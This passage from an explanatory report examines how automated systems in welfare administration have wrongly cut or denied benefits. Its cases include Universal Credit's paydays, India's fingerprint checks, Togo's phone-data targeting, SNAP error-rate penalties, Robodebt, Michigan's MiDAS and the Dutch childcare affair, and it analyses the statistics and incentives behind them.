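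GAO also reports that 26 states skipped the records check for some groups, such as disabled people or those over 65, often because their files were in older systems with no link to the necessary data. As a result, people who might find a form especially hard were more likely to get one. Software errors could also help claimants, as when a defect in California kept about 175,000 people on Medicaid after they should have left.

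### Universal Credit and the early payday

Britain's Universal Credit receives earnings data automatically, and people normally apply and manage their claims online. The government argues that this encourages claimants to learn digital skills they can use elsewhere, but it adds to the burden of claiming for people without those skills. Wu and Meyer see a "striking resemblance" between the problems in Universal Credit's roll-out and those in Indiana.

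The earnings feed spares most employees from having to report their wages. Employers send details of salary payments to the tax authority, which passes them to the Department for Work and Pensions. Each claimant has a monthly assessment period that starts on the date of their claim. If wages in that period exceed a "work allowance", which is the amount some claimants can earn before their benefit falls, the computer calculates

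award = maximum award − 0.63 × (wages − work allowance)

These were the rules in 2020, when the allowance was £292 a month for a parent who also received help with housing costs. If the feed shows no wages for a period, the computer normally counts them as zero.

Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month and could get up to about £950 in Universal Credit. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. Each of her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Whenever the last day of the month fell on a weekend, she was paid early, so one assessment period included two salaries and the next included none. The awards below are calculated at the 2020 rates.

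| Assessment period | Wages counted | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | £472 | £837 |
| With two salaries | £944 | £539 |
| The next one, with none | £0 | £950 |

Johnson would get £1,673 over two ordinary periods, but £1,489 when her wages fell unevenly and one period had none. She would lose the £184 difference for good each time, because she could not use the allowance in the period without wages. Thousands of people were in the same position. The swings also made it hard to budget, and some claimants ran up overdraft fees or fell behind with the rent.

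Johnson and three other mothers took the department to court. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal agreed that the regulations required this calculation, but ruled that it was irrational, and therefore unlawful, not to make an exception. The department had argued that the system needed simple inputs that a computer could process without an official's judgement. It estimated that changing the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, and that correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half. Lady Justice Rose replied that weekends and bank holidays are predictable, and that such a sophisticated program could surely recognise an early payday. She added that the department had already made many other changes "without fatally upsetting the computer". In October 2020, the department introduced regulations to let it move a salary payment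 to a different assessment period.

Jed Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, calls the double counting an arbitrary consequence of the computer system's design. The British software followed regulations that the government had written with automation in mind, unlike the software in the American household fault, which departed from the law. Checking the British code against the regulations would therefore have missed the problem, but a trial run with a year of real paydays would have exposed it.

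### Contractors and the American systems in 2026

Private companies often build and run the American systems, under contracts routinely worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *Senators Press Deloitte, Other Contractors on Errors in Medicaid Eligibility Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2025) describes how widespread faults in systems run by the consulting firm Deloitte wrongly deprived people of health cover and other benefits. Repairs can cost millions of dollars and take years. In October 2025, four senators wrote to Deloitte and three other contractors, GDIT, Gainwell and Conduent, to demand answers. Three advocacy groups had complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 about Deloitte's system in Texas.

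Outsiders usually discover such faults only after many people have lost benefits. Digital Government Hub found no state that publishes its eligibility rules as open code, and even state officials may have limited access to a contractor's software. It recommends an official, machine-readable version of the rules that anyone could inspect. Publishing the code with a set of test families would probably have revealed the household fault, since one test family with a parent over the limit and a child under it would have been enough. It would not have revealed Indiana's missing documents, which were an administrative failure.

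States are now changing these systems in a hurry. *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* (Pradhan and Liss, 2026) cites consultants and advocates who expected the June 2026 federal rules on Medicaid's work condition to make states discard months of work, with less than seven months left to prepare. The federal government later offered to postpone enforcement, which gives some states more time for testing. States also had older faults to correct. Nearly all of them had needed at least one temporary fix during the post-pandemic renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS sets Medicaid renewal compliance deadlines*.

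Some states are trying out generative AI while parts of their benefit systems still run on mainframes programmed in COBOL, a language from around 1960. A language model that reads payslips well will be of limited use if the older system cannot accept its output.

Renewing benefits from existing records also faces a political obstacle. Digital Government Hub reports that some states began to reconsider how much information their programmes should share after the Trump administration gave immigration authorities data on Medicaid recipients and asked states for similar data on people receiving SNAP. Sharing less might protect immigrant families, but states would have less data for automatic renewals, so more people would have to fill in forms.

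## Identity checks and eligibility scored from data

An agency can renew a benefit from records only if it can tell whose records they are and the records show how poor the person is. Some claimants cannot prove their identity in the way the system requires. In much of the world, governments also have no record of what most people earn, so they estimate need from other data. A failed identity check or a wrong estimate can cause an eligible person to lose a benefit before anyone has looked at their actual circumstances.

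### Two Indian trials of fingerprint checks

An identity check can stop someone from collecting a payment in another person's name, but it doesn't show whether the claimant is poor. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022) make this distinction in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, a review of a decade of biometric checks that includes two of their own large randomised trials.

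The first trial tested fingerprint-linked smartcards that the state of Andhra Pradesh was introducing to pay pensions and wages from a public-works scheme. The scheme guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. A lottery decided which of 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people, got the cards first. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) compared the early subdistricts with the late ones after two years. Households in the early group earned 24% more from the public works, although the government spent no more. Officials had been recording work that nobody did and keeping the wages, and the cards made this harder. The share of money that went missing fell by 12.7 percentage points, from about 31%. Workers also got their wages 6 to 10 days sooner, and more households found work on the scheme.

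Fingerprints explain only part of the improvement. Payments became faster for everyone in the villages that switched, with or without a card, because local people were hired under the new system to pay out the cash. But theft fell only among people who had cards.

The second trial tested identity checks for food rations in the state of Jharkhand. The checks used Aadhaar, India's national identity number, which is linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. From 2016 the state gave ration shops machines to check customers' fingerprints, again in an order set by lottery. The checks alone saved no money, and about 20% of the value of the rations still went missing, because a shopkeeper can scan a customer's finger and then hand over less rice than the customer is due. People also made more wasted trips to the shop, and those who had not yet linked their ration card to an Aadhaar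 number received about 10% less.

In July 2017 Jharkhand began using the machines' records to cut deliveries to the shops, a step called reconciliation. A shop that had recorded handing out 70 of its 100 kilos would get only 70 the next month. The value of grain deliveries fell by 31% in the first month. By matching the records to household surveys, Muralidharan and his co-authors estimated that about 70% of this fall came from less theft and the other 30% from food that entitled households lost. The state also counted grain left over from earlier months, but shopkeepers had already sold much of it or let it spoil, so some shops had little to give out.

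| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Public-works wages and pensions (cash) | Food rations |
| Introduction | Gradual, after four years of pilots elsewhere | Over 90% of shops within six months |
| Was the check compulsory? | No | Yes, while about 23% of recipients had unlinked cards |
| If the fingerprint failed | Prints on paper, or a trusted local official | A code sent by text message, useless without a phone |
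| Who gained from reduced theft? | Recipients | The government |

Muralidharan and his colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the states' goals, shown in the last row. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service, while Jharkhand wanted to save money. They regard saving money as a legitimate political choice, since it frees funds for other programmes. In the published version of the Jharkhand study, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025), they estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point.

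In their reply, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and other researchers dispute that reconciliation led to a lasting reduction in theft. The effect largely faded within three months, and the state abandoned the policy within four. Over that whole period, cardholders bore 49% of the cut in deliveries. The researchers describe the savings as a one-off recovery of grain stolen earlier. They add that reconciliation needs complete sales records, which a simpler smartcard could provide.

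Both sides agree that the fingerprint checks alone did harm without reducing theft. The evidence for savings from reconciliation is weaker than the evidence for harm from the checks, because Jharkhand introduced reconciliation everywhere at once, leaving no control group.

Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that had no Aadhaar number attached, calling them fake. According to The Wire, the researchers' survey found that close to 88% of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households. Drèze and his co-authors say that nobody told the cardholders about the cancellations, and that these cardholders tended to be poorer and less educated.

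Government accounts would have been misleading in both states, and only the household surveys showed what had happened. In Andhra Pradesh, spending did not change even though theft fell by two-fifths. In Jharkhand, spending fell partly because entitled people got less food.

Fingerprint failures are rarely the main obstacle to getting benefits in India. Muralidharan and his co-authors cite a 2019 survey in which Aadhaar problems kept 1.5% of people from their rations, while other problems kept out 3.2%. For public works, Aadhaar problems kept out 1% and other problems 31%. But recipients face these checks repeatedly, and in Rajasthan fewer than a quarter got through on the first attempt, though about 96% did within four.

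### Selfies for unemployment claims

American states added identity checks to unemployment insurance after criminals used stolen identities to claim it during the pandemic. Many hired a private company, ID.me, whose software compares a claimant's selfie with the photo on an identity document. Claimants the software could not match had to speak to a staff member by video.

The Indian evidence suggests that such a system should be judged by what happens after a failed match. Suppose a million genuine claimants apply in a recession and the software rejects 5% of them, or 50,000 people. If staff can handle 2,000 video calls a day, the last of these people will wait 25 days without any income from the benefit. Halving the error rate would halve the wait, but so would doubling the staff or letting people show their papers at a local office. The people most likely to fail the match may also be the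 least able to use the video call, since an old phone with a poor camera can cause both problems.

### Guessing consumption from a roof and a motorbike

Once a claimant has proved their identity, the agency still has to judge their need. Where most people farm or work informally, it has no payslips or tax returns to consult. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use a proxy means test instead, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Researchers first survey a sample of households in detail, then use a regression to find how visible traits relate to what each household consumes:

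predicted consumption = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a trait, such as the number of children or the type of roof, and each b is its weight. Officials record these traits for all the remaining households, and the programme pays those whose predicted consumption is below a cut-off.

The formula can give the wrong result even when officials apply it perfectly. Suppose it starts at $2.20 per person a day, subtracts $0.20 for each child and adds $0.70 for a motorbike, and the cut-off is $1.90. A family with three children bought a motorbike when the father had steady work. He has since lost the job, they cannot afford fuel, and they live on $1.40 each. The formula predicts 2.20 − 0.60 + 0.70 = $2.30, so they get nothing. Their neighbours have two children, no motorbike and a son who sends money from the city. They live on $2.40 each, but the formula predicts $1.80, so they are paid.

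Such mistakes are especially common among the very poor, for a mathematical reason. A regression pulls its predictions towards the average. If the traits explain a share R² of the variation in consumption, the average prediction for households that really consume y is roughly

mean + R² × (y − mean)

If mean consumption is $3 a day and the R² is 0.5, households living on $1 a day get an average prediction of $2, twice the true figure. *Reaching Poor People* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2017) found errors of about this size in sub-Saharan Africa. For the poorest fifth of households, the tests predicted consumption 50 to 100% above the real level. On average they classified 80% of poor households as not poor, ranging from 55% in Nigeria to 95% in Ethiopia.

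The tests kept out many better-off households, and in most countries they at least halved inclusion errors. A government can avoid some of the exclusion caused by inflated predictions by raising the cut-off or by paying a fixed number of households with the lowest scores. Raising the cut-off means paying more people who are not poor, and paying a fixed number depends on the test ranking households correctly. High exclusion is common in poverty-targeted schemes. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) cites a review of 42 such schemes in 25 countries, none of which had an exclusion error below 44%.

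Jordan's Takaful cash programme ranks applicants in a similar way. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that the programme's algorithm used 57 indicators, including car ownership and electricity use. A high electricity bill doesn't always mean a household is well off, because a poor family with an old refrigerator can have one too.

The Samagra Vedika system in the Indian state of Telangana has to establish both identity and need. It links records from different departments to find people who own things a poor household would not be expected to have. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that a widow had lost her subsidised food because the system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Unlike the motorbike in the example above, the car did not belong to the family being assessed.

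### Togo chooses recipients from phone records

Togo had no register of poor households when the pandemic closed its economy, and its last census dated from 2011. In April 2020 it launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme. People applied by dialling a code on any mobile phone and entering their voter number, and those who qualified received about $20 a month as mobile money. The first phase paid about 510,000 people in and around the capital whose voter registrations listed informal occupations, many of which the lockdown had stopped.

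In the second, rural phase, the government wanted to reach the poorest people but could pay only 29% of the people in the areas it chose. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) helped to design the selection, which they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They used wealth estimates derived from satellite images to pick the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons (its smallest districts). They then surveyed 8,915 phone users and trained a model to predict each person's poverty from their phone records, which show who called whom, when, for how long and through which mast (*Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, 2024). The survey took two weeks in September, and the rural programme was registering people by November.

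The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each method would miss. Aiken and colleagues simulated the national programme so that they could compare the methods with a proxy means test, which Togo lacked the data to run.

| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Informal occupations, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
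| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Proxy means test | not available | 37% |

The phone model was the best method available for the rural programme, but it still missed 53% of the people it was meant to find. Nationally, simply paying farm workers would have done slightly better. The rural figures measure poverty with a proxy means test, because a phone survey could not collect full data on consumption. That test explained only about 48% of the variation in consumption, so the 53% reflects disagreement with another estimate rather than a direct measure of hardship. The national figures do use measured consumption, but the 37% assumes a freshly calibrated proxy test, and real ones become less accurate with age. The phone model's precision also fell, by 10 to 14%,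 when the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, which nearly cancelled its advantage over choosing by district.

### People who are missing from the data

The algorithm was only the last of several places where people dropped out of rural Novissi. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. If these stages were independent, the share of the poorest people who got paid would be

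0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47 ≈ 0.14

A perfect algorithm would raise this to 29%, while keeping the imperfect algorithm but registering every eligible person would raise it to 47%. Even these figures overstate the programme's performance, because 27% of registrations came from phone numbers with no recent records, so the model could not score them.

Aiken and colleagues checked whether the model wrongly excluded women more often than men and found that it did not. But the check covered only households already matched to phone records, and in rural Togo 71% of men owned a phone, compared with 33% of women. People could register with a borrowed phone if they had their own SIM card, which must have helped, but a fair score doesn't help people who are missing from the data, and an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed the gap in phone ownership.

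*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for choosing the poorest 22,000 of 106,000 households in Bangladesh for payments of $300. Proxy means tests were the most accurate, but phone data became better value where a programme had to screen many households for each one it paid. If a home visit cost $5, visiting all 106,000 households would cost $530,000, about 8% of the $6.6 million paid out, while visiting ten million households to distribute the same sum would cost $50 million. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone-based selection would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

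### When a rich country cannot see incomes

Rich countries rarely need such methods because tax and payroll records cover most wages. Those records are less complete for people who combine income from several sources after losing a job. Few American states, for instance, planned to look up gig earnings for Medicaid's work requirement. If many more people lived on irregular earnings, an agency might be tempted to estimate their incomes from bank transactions, phone use or possessions.

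*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well phone records predict well-being in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 is perfect, was 0.20 to 0.59 for an index of household assets and 0.09 to 0.54 for consumption. The predictions of income were useless, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Predictions of food insecurity were also poor.

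This pattern matters for displaced workers because assets reflect years of past earnings. A bookkeeper who lost her job in March still has the car, the laptop and the phone contract in June. A model trained on last year's households would wrongly count these as signs of a salary, just as the formula made the same error with the motorbike. Rich countries have better data than Togo, and a model that tracked changes in spending might be more accurate. But Aiken and colleagues surveyed each country only once, so their study cannot show whether phone data detect a sudden loss of income.

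The first phase of Novissi may be a better precedent. It scored badly in the table because the poorest Togolese are mostly farmers, but it was meant to reach people whose work had stopped. It selected them by the occupation they had declared before the programme existed, when they had no reason to lie. A rich country could do something similar with payroll records, which are more reliable and show when a job ended and what it paid. This would still miss a freelance translator who stopped getting commissions, because no employer would have reported her as leaving.

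## Fraud scores, debt notices and the incentives behind them

Agencies also search their data for people they should not be paying. Suppose an agency has 100,000 cases, 3% of which contain an error, and uses a model that flags 90% of the cases with errors and 5% of the correct ones. The model flags 2,700 of the 3,000 cases with errors and 4,850 of the 97,000 correct cases. About 64% of the 7,550 flagged cases therefore contain no error.

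False flags outnumber true ones because correct cases are so much more common. If e is the share of cases with errors, d the share of errors the model catches and c the share of correct cases it clears,

share of flags that are false = (1 − e)(1 − c) / [(1 − e)(1 − c) + e × d]

If 10% of cases contained errors, a third of the same model's flags would be wrong. If only 3% did, the model would have to clear 99% of correct cases to reduce the share of false flags to 26%. Real systems can be about as imprecise as the example. In 2024 the Guardian published figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch on a British model that selected housing benefit claims for review. About two-thirds of the claims it marked as high-risk over three years turned out to be correct.

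The effect of a false flag depends on what the agency does next. If an official spends 20 minutes reading each file and contacts nobody, the 4,850 false flags take about 1,600 hours of staff time and claimants lose nothing. If the agency stops payment until the claimant sends in documents, 4,850 households go without money they are entitled to.

### When to stop a payment

Let p be the probability that a person is ineligible, Cw the cost of wrongly stopping an eligible person and Co the cost of continuing to pay an ineligible one. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cw, and paying has an expected cost of p × Co. Stopping is the better choice when

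p > Cw / (Cw + Co)

Suppose paying an ineligible person for another month wastes $500, while stopping an eligible person's payments does $2,000 of damage through late rent, expensive borrowing and hours on the phone. Stopping payments is then justified only if the chance that the person is ineligible is above 80%. The average flagged case in the example has only a 36% chance of containing an error, and many errors concern the amount, not eligibility, so the agency should keep paying while it checks.

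An agency that looks only at its own budget counts the whole $500, but it may count only $50 of the $2,000, the cost of reopening a file. Its threshold then falls to 50/550, or 9%, and it stops paying everyone the model flags. If the people it wrongly cuts off never complain, the threshold falls to zero.

Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, treats who bears the consequences of a mistake as the decisive difference between systems that support people and systems that control them. Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help, so a mistaken prediction leads the county to give some unnecessary assistance. When a fraud system makes a mistake, the claimant usually bears the consequences. Dedyaev also argues that budget politics favours control, since officials can count the money they recover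 but have trouble counting the crises they prevent.

### Which errors American states pay for

High payment error rates in the SNAP food-assistance programme will cost states large sums from October 2027. The federal government has always paid for the benefits themselves, but the 2025 tax and spending law requires states with error rates of 6% or more to share that cost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026), a state will pay 5% if its error rate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if it is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or more. Some states with the highest error rates get a delay.

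Most states are over the limit. The federal agriculture department put the national error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments (USDA, 2026). California issued $12.6 billion in benefits that year, so paying a 15% share of that would cost the state $1.9 billion.

On 6 December, the leaders of the agriculture committees in both houses of Congress released a draft farm bill that would postpone the start of cost sharing until fiscal 2030, according to Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026). The conservative House Freedom Caucus objects. Before November's elections, Republicans had offered only a one-year delay, according to Higham's *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill. Even if it does, states would still have reason to cut errors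 now, because a state's share normally depends on its error rate three years earlier.

The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments, excluding errors of $58 a month or less for eligible households, divided by all benefits paid. It covers only households that receive benefits, so it leaves out families the state wrongly refuses. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, points out that a state that refused every applicant would have an error rate of zero.

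USDA measures wrongful refusals in a separate statistic that does not affect what states pay. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a national error rate of 44.5% for fiscal 2023 among cases in which a state refused, stopped or suspended benefits. The rate counts late or unclear notices and faulty procedures as well as inaccurate decisions, which occurred in 17% of cases. FRAC therefore misreads the rate when it takes a figure above 50% to mean that a state wrongly turned away more than half of its eligible applicants and participants.

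Even 17% is about one decision in six, and the statistic also misses some people because, as FRAC explains, an applicant who never gets through to a caseworker for the required interview counts as properly refused. The federal government paid bonuses to states that did well on this and other measures until Congress abolished them in 2018. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), an analysis by the Better Government Lab, says states now face no penalty for improperly refusing or ending benefits.

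### Does the error rate reward refusals?

The formula does not simply reward a smaller caseload. Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, shows that adding a household lowers a state's error rate whenever

expected error for the household / its benefit < the state's current error rate

Suppose a state has a 10% error rate and two eligible households, each due $300 a month. One has steady wages and a 5% chance that the state gets its benefit wrong by $180. Its expected error is $9, or 3% of the benefit, so enrolling it improves the state's rate. The other has changing hours, a lodger who may or may not count as part of the household, and a 25% chance of the same mistake. Its expected error is $45, or 15%, so enrolling it makes the rate worse. The state therefore has reason to prefer eligible people who are easy to document over those who are not. In Kleven and Kopczuk's model, heavy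 scrutiny also deterred eligible people who were hard to document.

Risky households are hard to identify in advance. The Better Government Lab's analysis of audited cases from 2017 to 2023 found that self-employed people often had small errors but were less likely than employees to have errors above the tolerance. That is mildly encouraging for people who turn to freelance work after losing a job. However, the public data leave out households that auditors found completely ineligible.

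The formula also favours the people a state does enrol. It divides errors by the amount paid, so if a household is due $300, paying it $400 gives an error of 25% (100/400), while paying it $200 gives 50% (100/200). An overpayment of up to $58 doesn't count as an error, and it slightly lowers the state's error rate by increasing the total paid. Corinth is unsure whether Congress knows this.

Whether states are responding by turning eligible people away is disputed. The main example is Arizona, where the number of recipients has roughly halved. ProPublica reported that interviews suggested eligible people were being refused because of the state's efforts to comply with the law and cuts at the agency. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* reports that participation in Arizona fell by 24.5% among adults and 26.3% among children between July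 and November 2025. The tougher work rule for adults should have produced a bigger fall among adults, so it is unlikely to be the main cause.

Nationally, the pattern is much less clear. Corinth used the law's odd exemptions to compare states with different incentives to cut errors. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the number of SNAP households fell by an average of 10.3% in the states with the strongest incentive and 7.2% in those with the weakest. Without Arizona, the first figure drops to 9.0%, and the differences were not statistically significant. This counts against the claim that states cut their rolls in proportion to the money at stake, but it does not rule out a response common to all states, many of which may not have known exactly which group they would fall into.

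The penalty also has a reasonable defence. AEI's *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* (2026) argues that payment errors, many of them correctable mistakes, harm low-income households most. Underpaid families go short, and overpaid families may have to repay. This is a good reason to penalise wrong payments, but it applies at least as strongly to wrongful refusals.

### AI checks before payment

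States under this pressure want to catch mistakes before they pay. In a pre-authorisation review, an experienced official rechecks a case after a caseworker has decided it but before the money goes out. Officials can't recheck every case. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used audited SNAP cases from fiscal 2024 to simulate three ways of choosing which cases to recheck.

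In one method, officials look for mistakes in the cases with the highest risk scores. In another, a language model reads each file and flags particular discrepancies, such as a wage that differs from the payslip. A combined method uses the risk scores to decide which flags officials check first. Officials then search the unflagged cases.

| | Searching a high-risk case | Checking an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
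| Time | 10 minutes for each part of the case | 5 minutes |
| Chance that a real error gets corrected | 50% | 80% |
| Errors it can find | Any in the parts checked | Only those visible in the file |
| Other assumptions | Officials check the same parts of every case | AI flags 80% of visible errors, and 80% of flags are right |

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% limit, the combined method brought 26 below it, risk scores alone 25 and AI flags alone 19. Where both of the first two methods succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time. California got below 6% quickly with AI flags alone. Massachusetts could not, because too many of its errors, such as unreported second jobs, did not show up in the file.

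Chohlas-Wood simulated the AI flags instead of having an AI system read files. The simulation took errors that auditors had already found, assumed which kinds a model could see, and generated the flags at random. Much of the cost advantage follows from the assumptions in the table. Checking a flag corrects an average of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 errors in five minutes, or one error about every 8 minutes. If one in five of the case parts that officials search contains an error, searching corrects one every 100 minutes. When Chohlas-Wood changed the assumptions one at a time, the combined method stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions, but AI flags alone could bring as few as 14 or as many as 27 jurisdictions below the limit, depending on which errors the AI could see.

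The assumption that four flags in five are right needs checking, because in the fraud example only 36% were. Comparing a typed figure with a payslip is easier than predicting who is dishonest, so a language model may reach 80%, but a pilot would have to confirm this. The costs exclude building the system and correcting the errors. The public data omit ineligible households, so the starting error rates are a few percentage points too low in most states, which makes the 6% target easier to reach.

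Above all, the simulation does not measure what happens to applicants. A review before payment delays the payment, and an official who can't resolve a flag may ask for another document. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges both risks and says the results do not establish whether such tools would reduce wrongful refusals. A state could reach the same 6% error rate by correcting figures, as in the simulation, or by demanding so much proof that people with complicated lives give up.

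### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, looked for past overpayments by comparing people's annual tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency every fortnight. If the two did not match, the agency told the person to explain the difference online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the system averaged the income their employer had reported over a longer period, often the whole period of employment the employer had given, and used that average to calculate a debt.

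Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then has no shifts for 13 fortnights, correctly reports no income and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. Her employer lists her as employed all year. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$500 |
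| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$550 | A$350 |
| Benefit paid over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$7,150 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$2,600 |

The student owes nothing, and her annual income is recorded correctly in both places. The debt comes entirely from assuming that she earned the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the data for the official inquiry, explained in The Conversation that such steady earnings were especially unlikely for students and for people without standard full-time hours. Averaging was therefore least accurate for the people most likely to need a benefit for part of the year. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that" when he first warned about the problem in 2017.

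Before Robodebt, officials had generally asked employers for pay dates. Robodebt moved that work to claimants, who might have to find payslips from as far back as 2010. A person who had moved house, lost the papers or not understood the letter got a debt by default. Not replying also counted against people in Nebraska's Medicaid checks, but under Robodebt they had to repay money they had already spent.

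The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by an Australian financial regulator, notes that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. By then, the government had raised unlawful debts of about A$1.7 billion against more than 400,000 people. According to a summary from the foreign ministry, DFAT, the commission also heard that welfare fraud was minuscule, although ministers had given the opposite impression for years.

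### Michigan automates the accusation

In 2013, the US state of Michigan started using MiDAS, an unemployment insurance system that automated decisions about fraud. When MiDAS found a mismatch between a claim and an employer's records, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that they no longer used. According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system automatically found the person guilty of fraud if they did not reply within ten days or gave an answer that it classed as unsatisfactory. MiDAS could also create false mismatches by spreading a quarter's wages over weeks in which the person had not worked.

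MiDAS treated a mismatch as proof that someone had lied, although a mismatch can show at most that they received too much. Michigan could demand the benefits back plus a penalty of four times the amount, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed about 22,400 fraud findings that the computer had made without human involvement and reversed 93% of them. Dedyaev counts tens of thousands of people falsely accused, and notes that it took nine years and a $20 million settlement to reverse a system started by one administrative decision.

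### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

In the Netherlands, machine learning helped select the parents who were harmed, but a rigid law caused most of the financial damage. The Dutch tax authority paid working parents an advance towards childcare, and parents had to cover part of the cost themselves. For years, the authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to none of the benefit. For example, a parent who received €10,000 towards a €12,000 bill but could document only €1,700 of her €2,000 share would have had to repay all €10,000 because of the missing €300. The authority also often refused payment plans to parents it suspected of intent or gross negligence.

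From 2013, a risk model scored applications and sent those with the highest scores to officials for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model learned from earlier cases and that its risk factors included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials had to look for something wrong without knowing why a score was high. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a missing receipt was enough for an applicant to lose the whole benefit.

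Officials also targeted whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, without using a model. Tens of thousands of families were affected, many of them with migrant backgrounds, and some lost their homes. The country's highest administrative court abandoned the strict interpretation in 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A perfectly fair model would have spread the ruinous debts more evenly among parents, but a proportionate repayment rule would have reduced the debt in the example to a few hundred euros for any parent the model selected.

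### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid repeating the affair. Its Smart Check model was meant to replace caseworkers' judgement about which applications for means-tested cash aid needed closer investigation. According to a 2025 reconstruction by MIT Technology Review, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city chose a type of model whose scores people could inspect and left out nationality, gender and age. It also consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias before using it, but its own advisory council of benefit recipients still objected.

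The first version of the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than people of Dutch background. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this, because other characteristics can vary with it. The developers reduced the gap by giving some past cases more weight in training. But when the city tried the model on new applications in 2023, it was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city dropped it.

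The pilot succeeded in that it stopped the city from adopting a poor system. It also shows that fairness testing is limited, because a correction that balances mistakes among past applicants may not balance them among future ones, particularly when the training data come from people officials had already chosen to investigate. Balancing mistakes between groups doesn't necessarily reduce their total number either. Developers could divide the 4,850 false flags in the opening example evenly between groups without removing any of them.

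### Sweden, France and Britain defend their models

In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that a model used in Sweden disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners for checks on a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained code from the national family benefits fund, whose model gave households a higher risk score if they had a low income or were unemployed. Britain's welfare department analysed its own model for screening requests for Universal Credit advances and found that results differed by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

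The agencies all say that a person, not the model, decides what happens to the claim. The Swedish agency added that publishing details would help people to cheat. The French fund says that it is looking for wrong payments, not dishonest people, and that wrong payments are more common where incomes change often. Some of its checks find that a household is owed money. The British department judged its model reasonable and proportionate, and saw no immediate concern about discrimination.

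The French argument is partly right. Benefits with complicated income tests do produce more errors, so a model that selects poorer households may be reflecting a real difference in error rates. But even an accurate model can select many people whose claims are correct. Suppose 6% of single parents' claims contain errors, compared with 3% of other claims. An agency that checked single parents at random would find twice as many errors per check as it would among other claimants, but 94 out of every 100 people it checked would have a correct claim. Requiring a person to make the decision protects them from having their payments stopped automatically, but they still face the letters, interviews and delays that come with a check.

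### Harm from AI and harm from simple rules

| System | How it selected people | What did most of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed data-matching rules | Debts based on averaged income |
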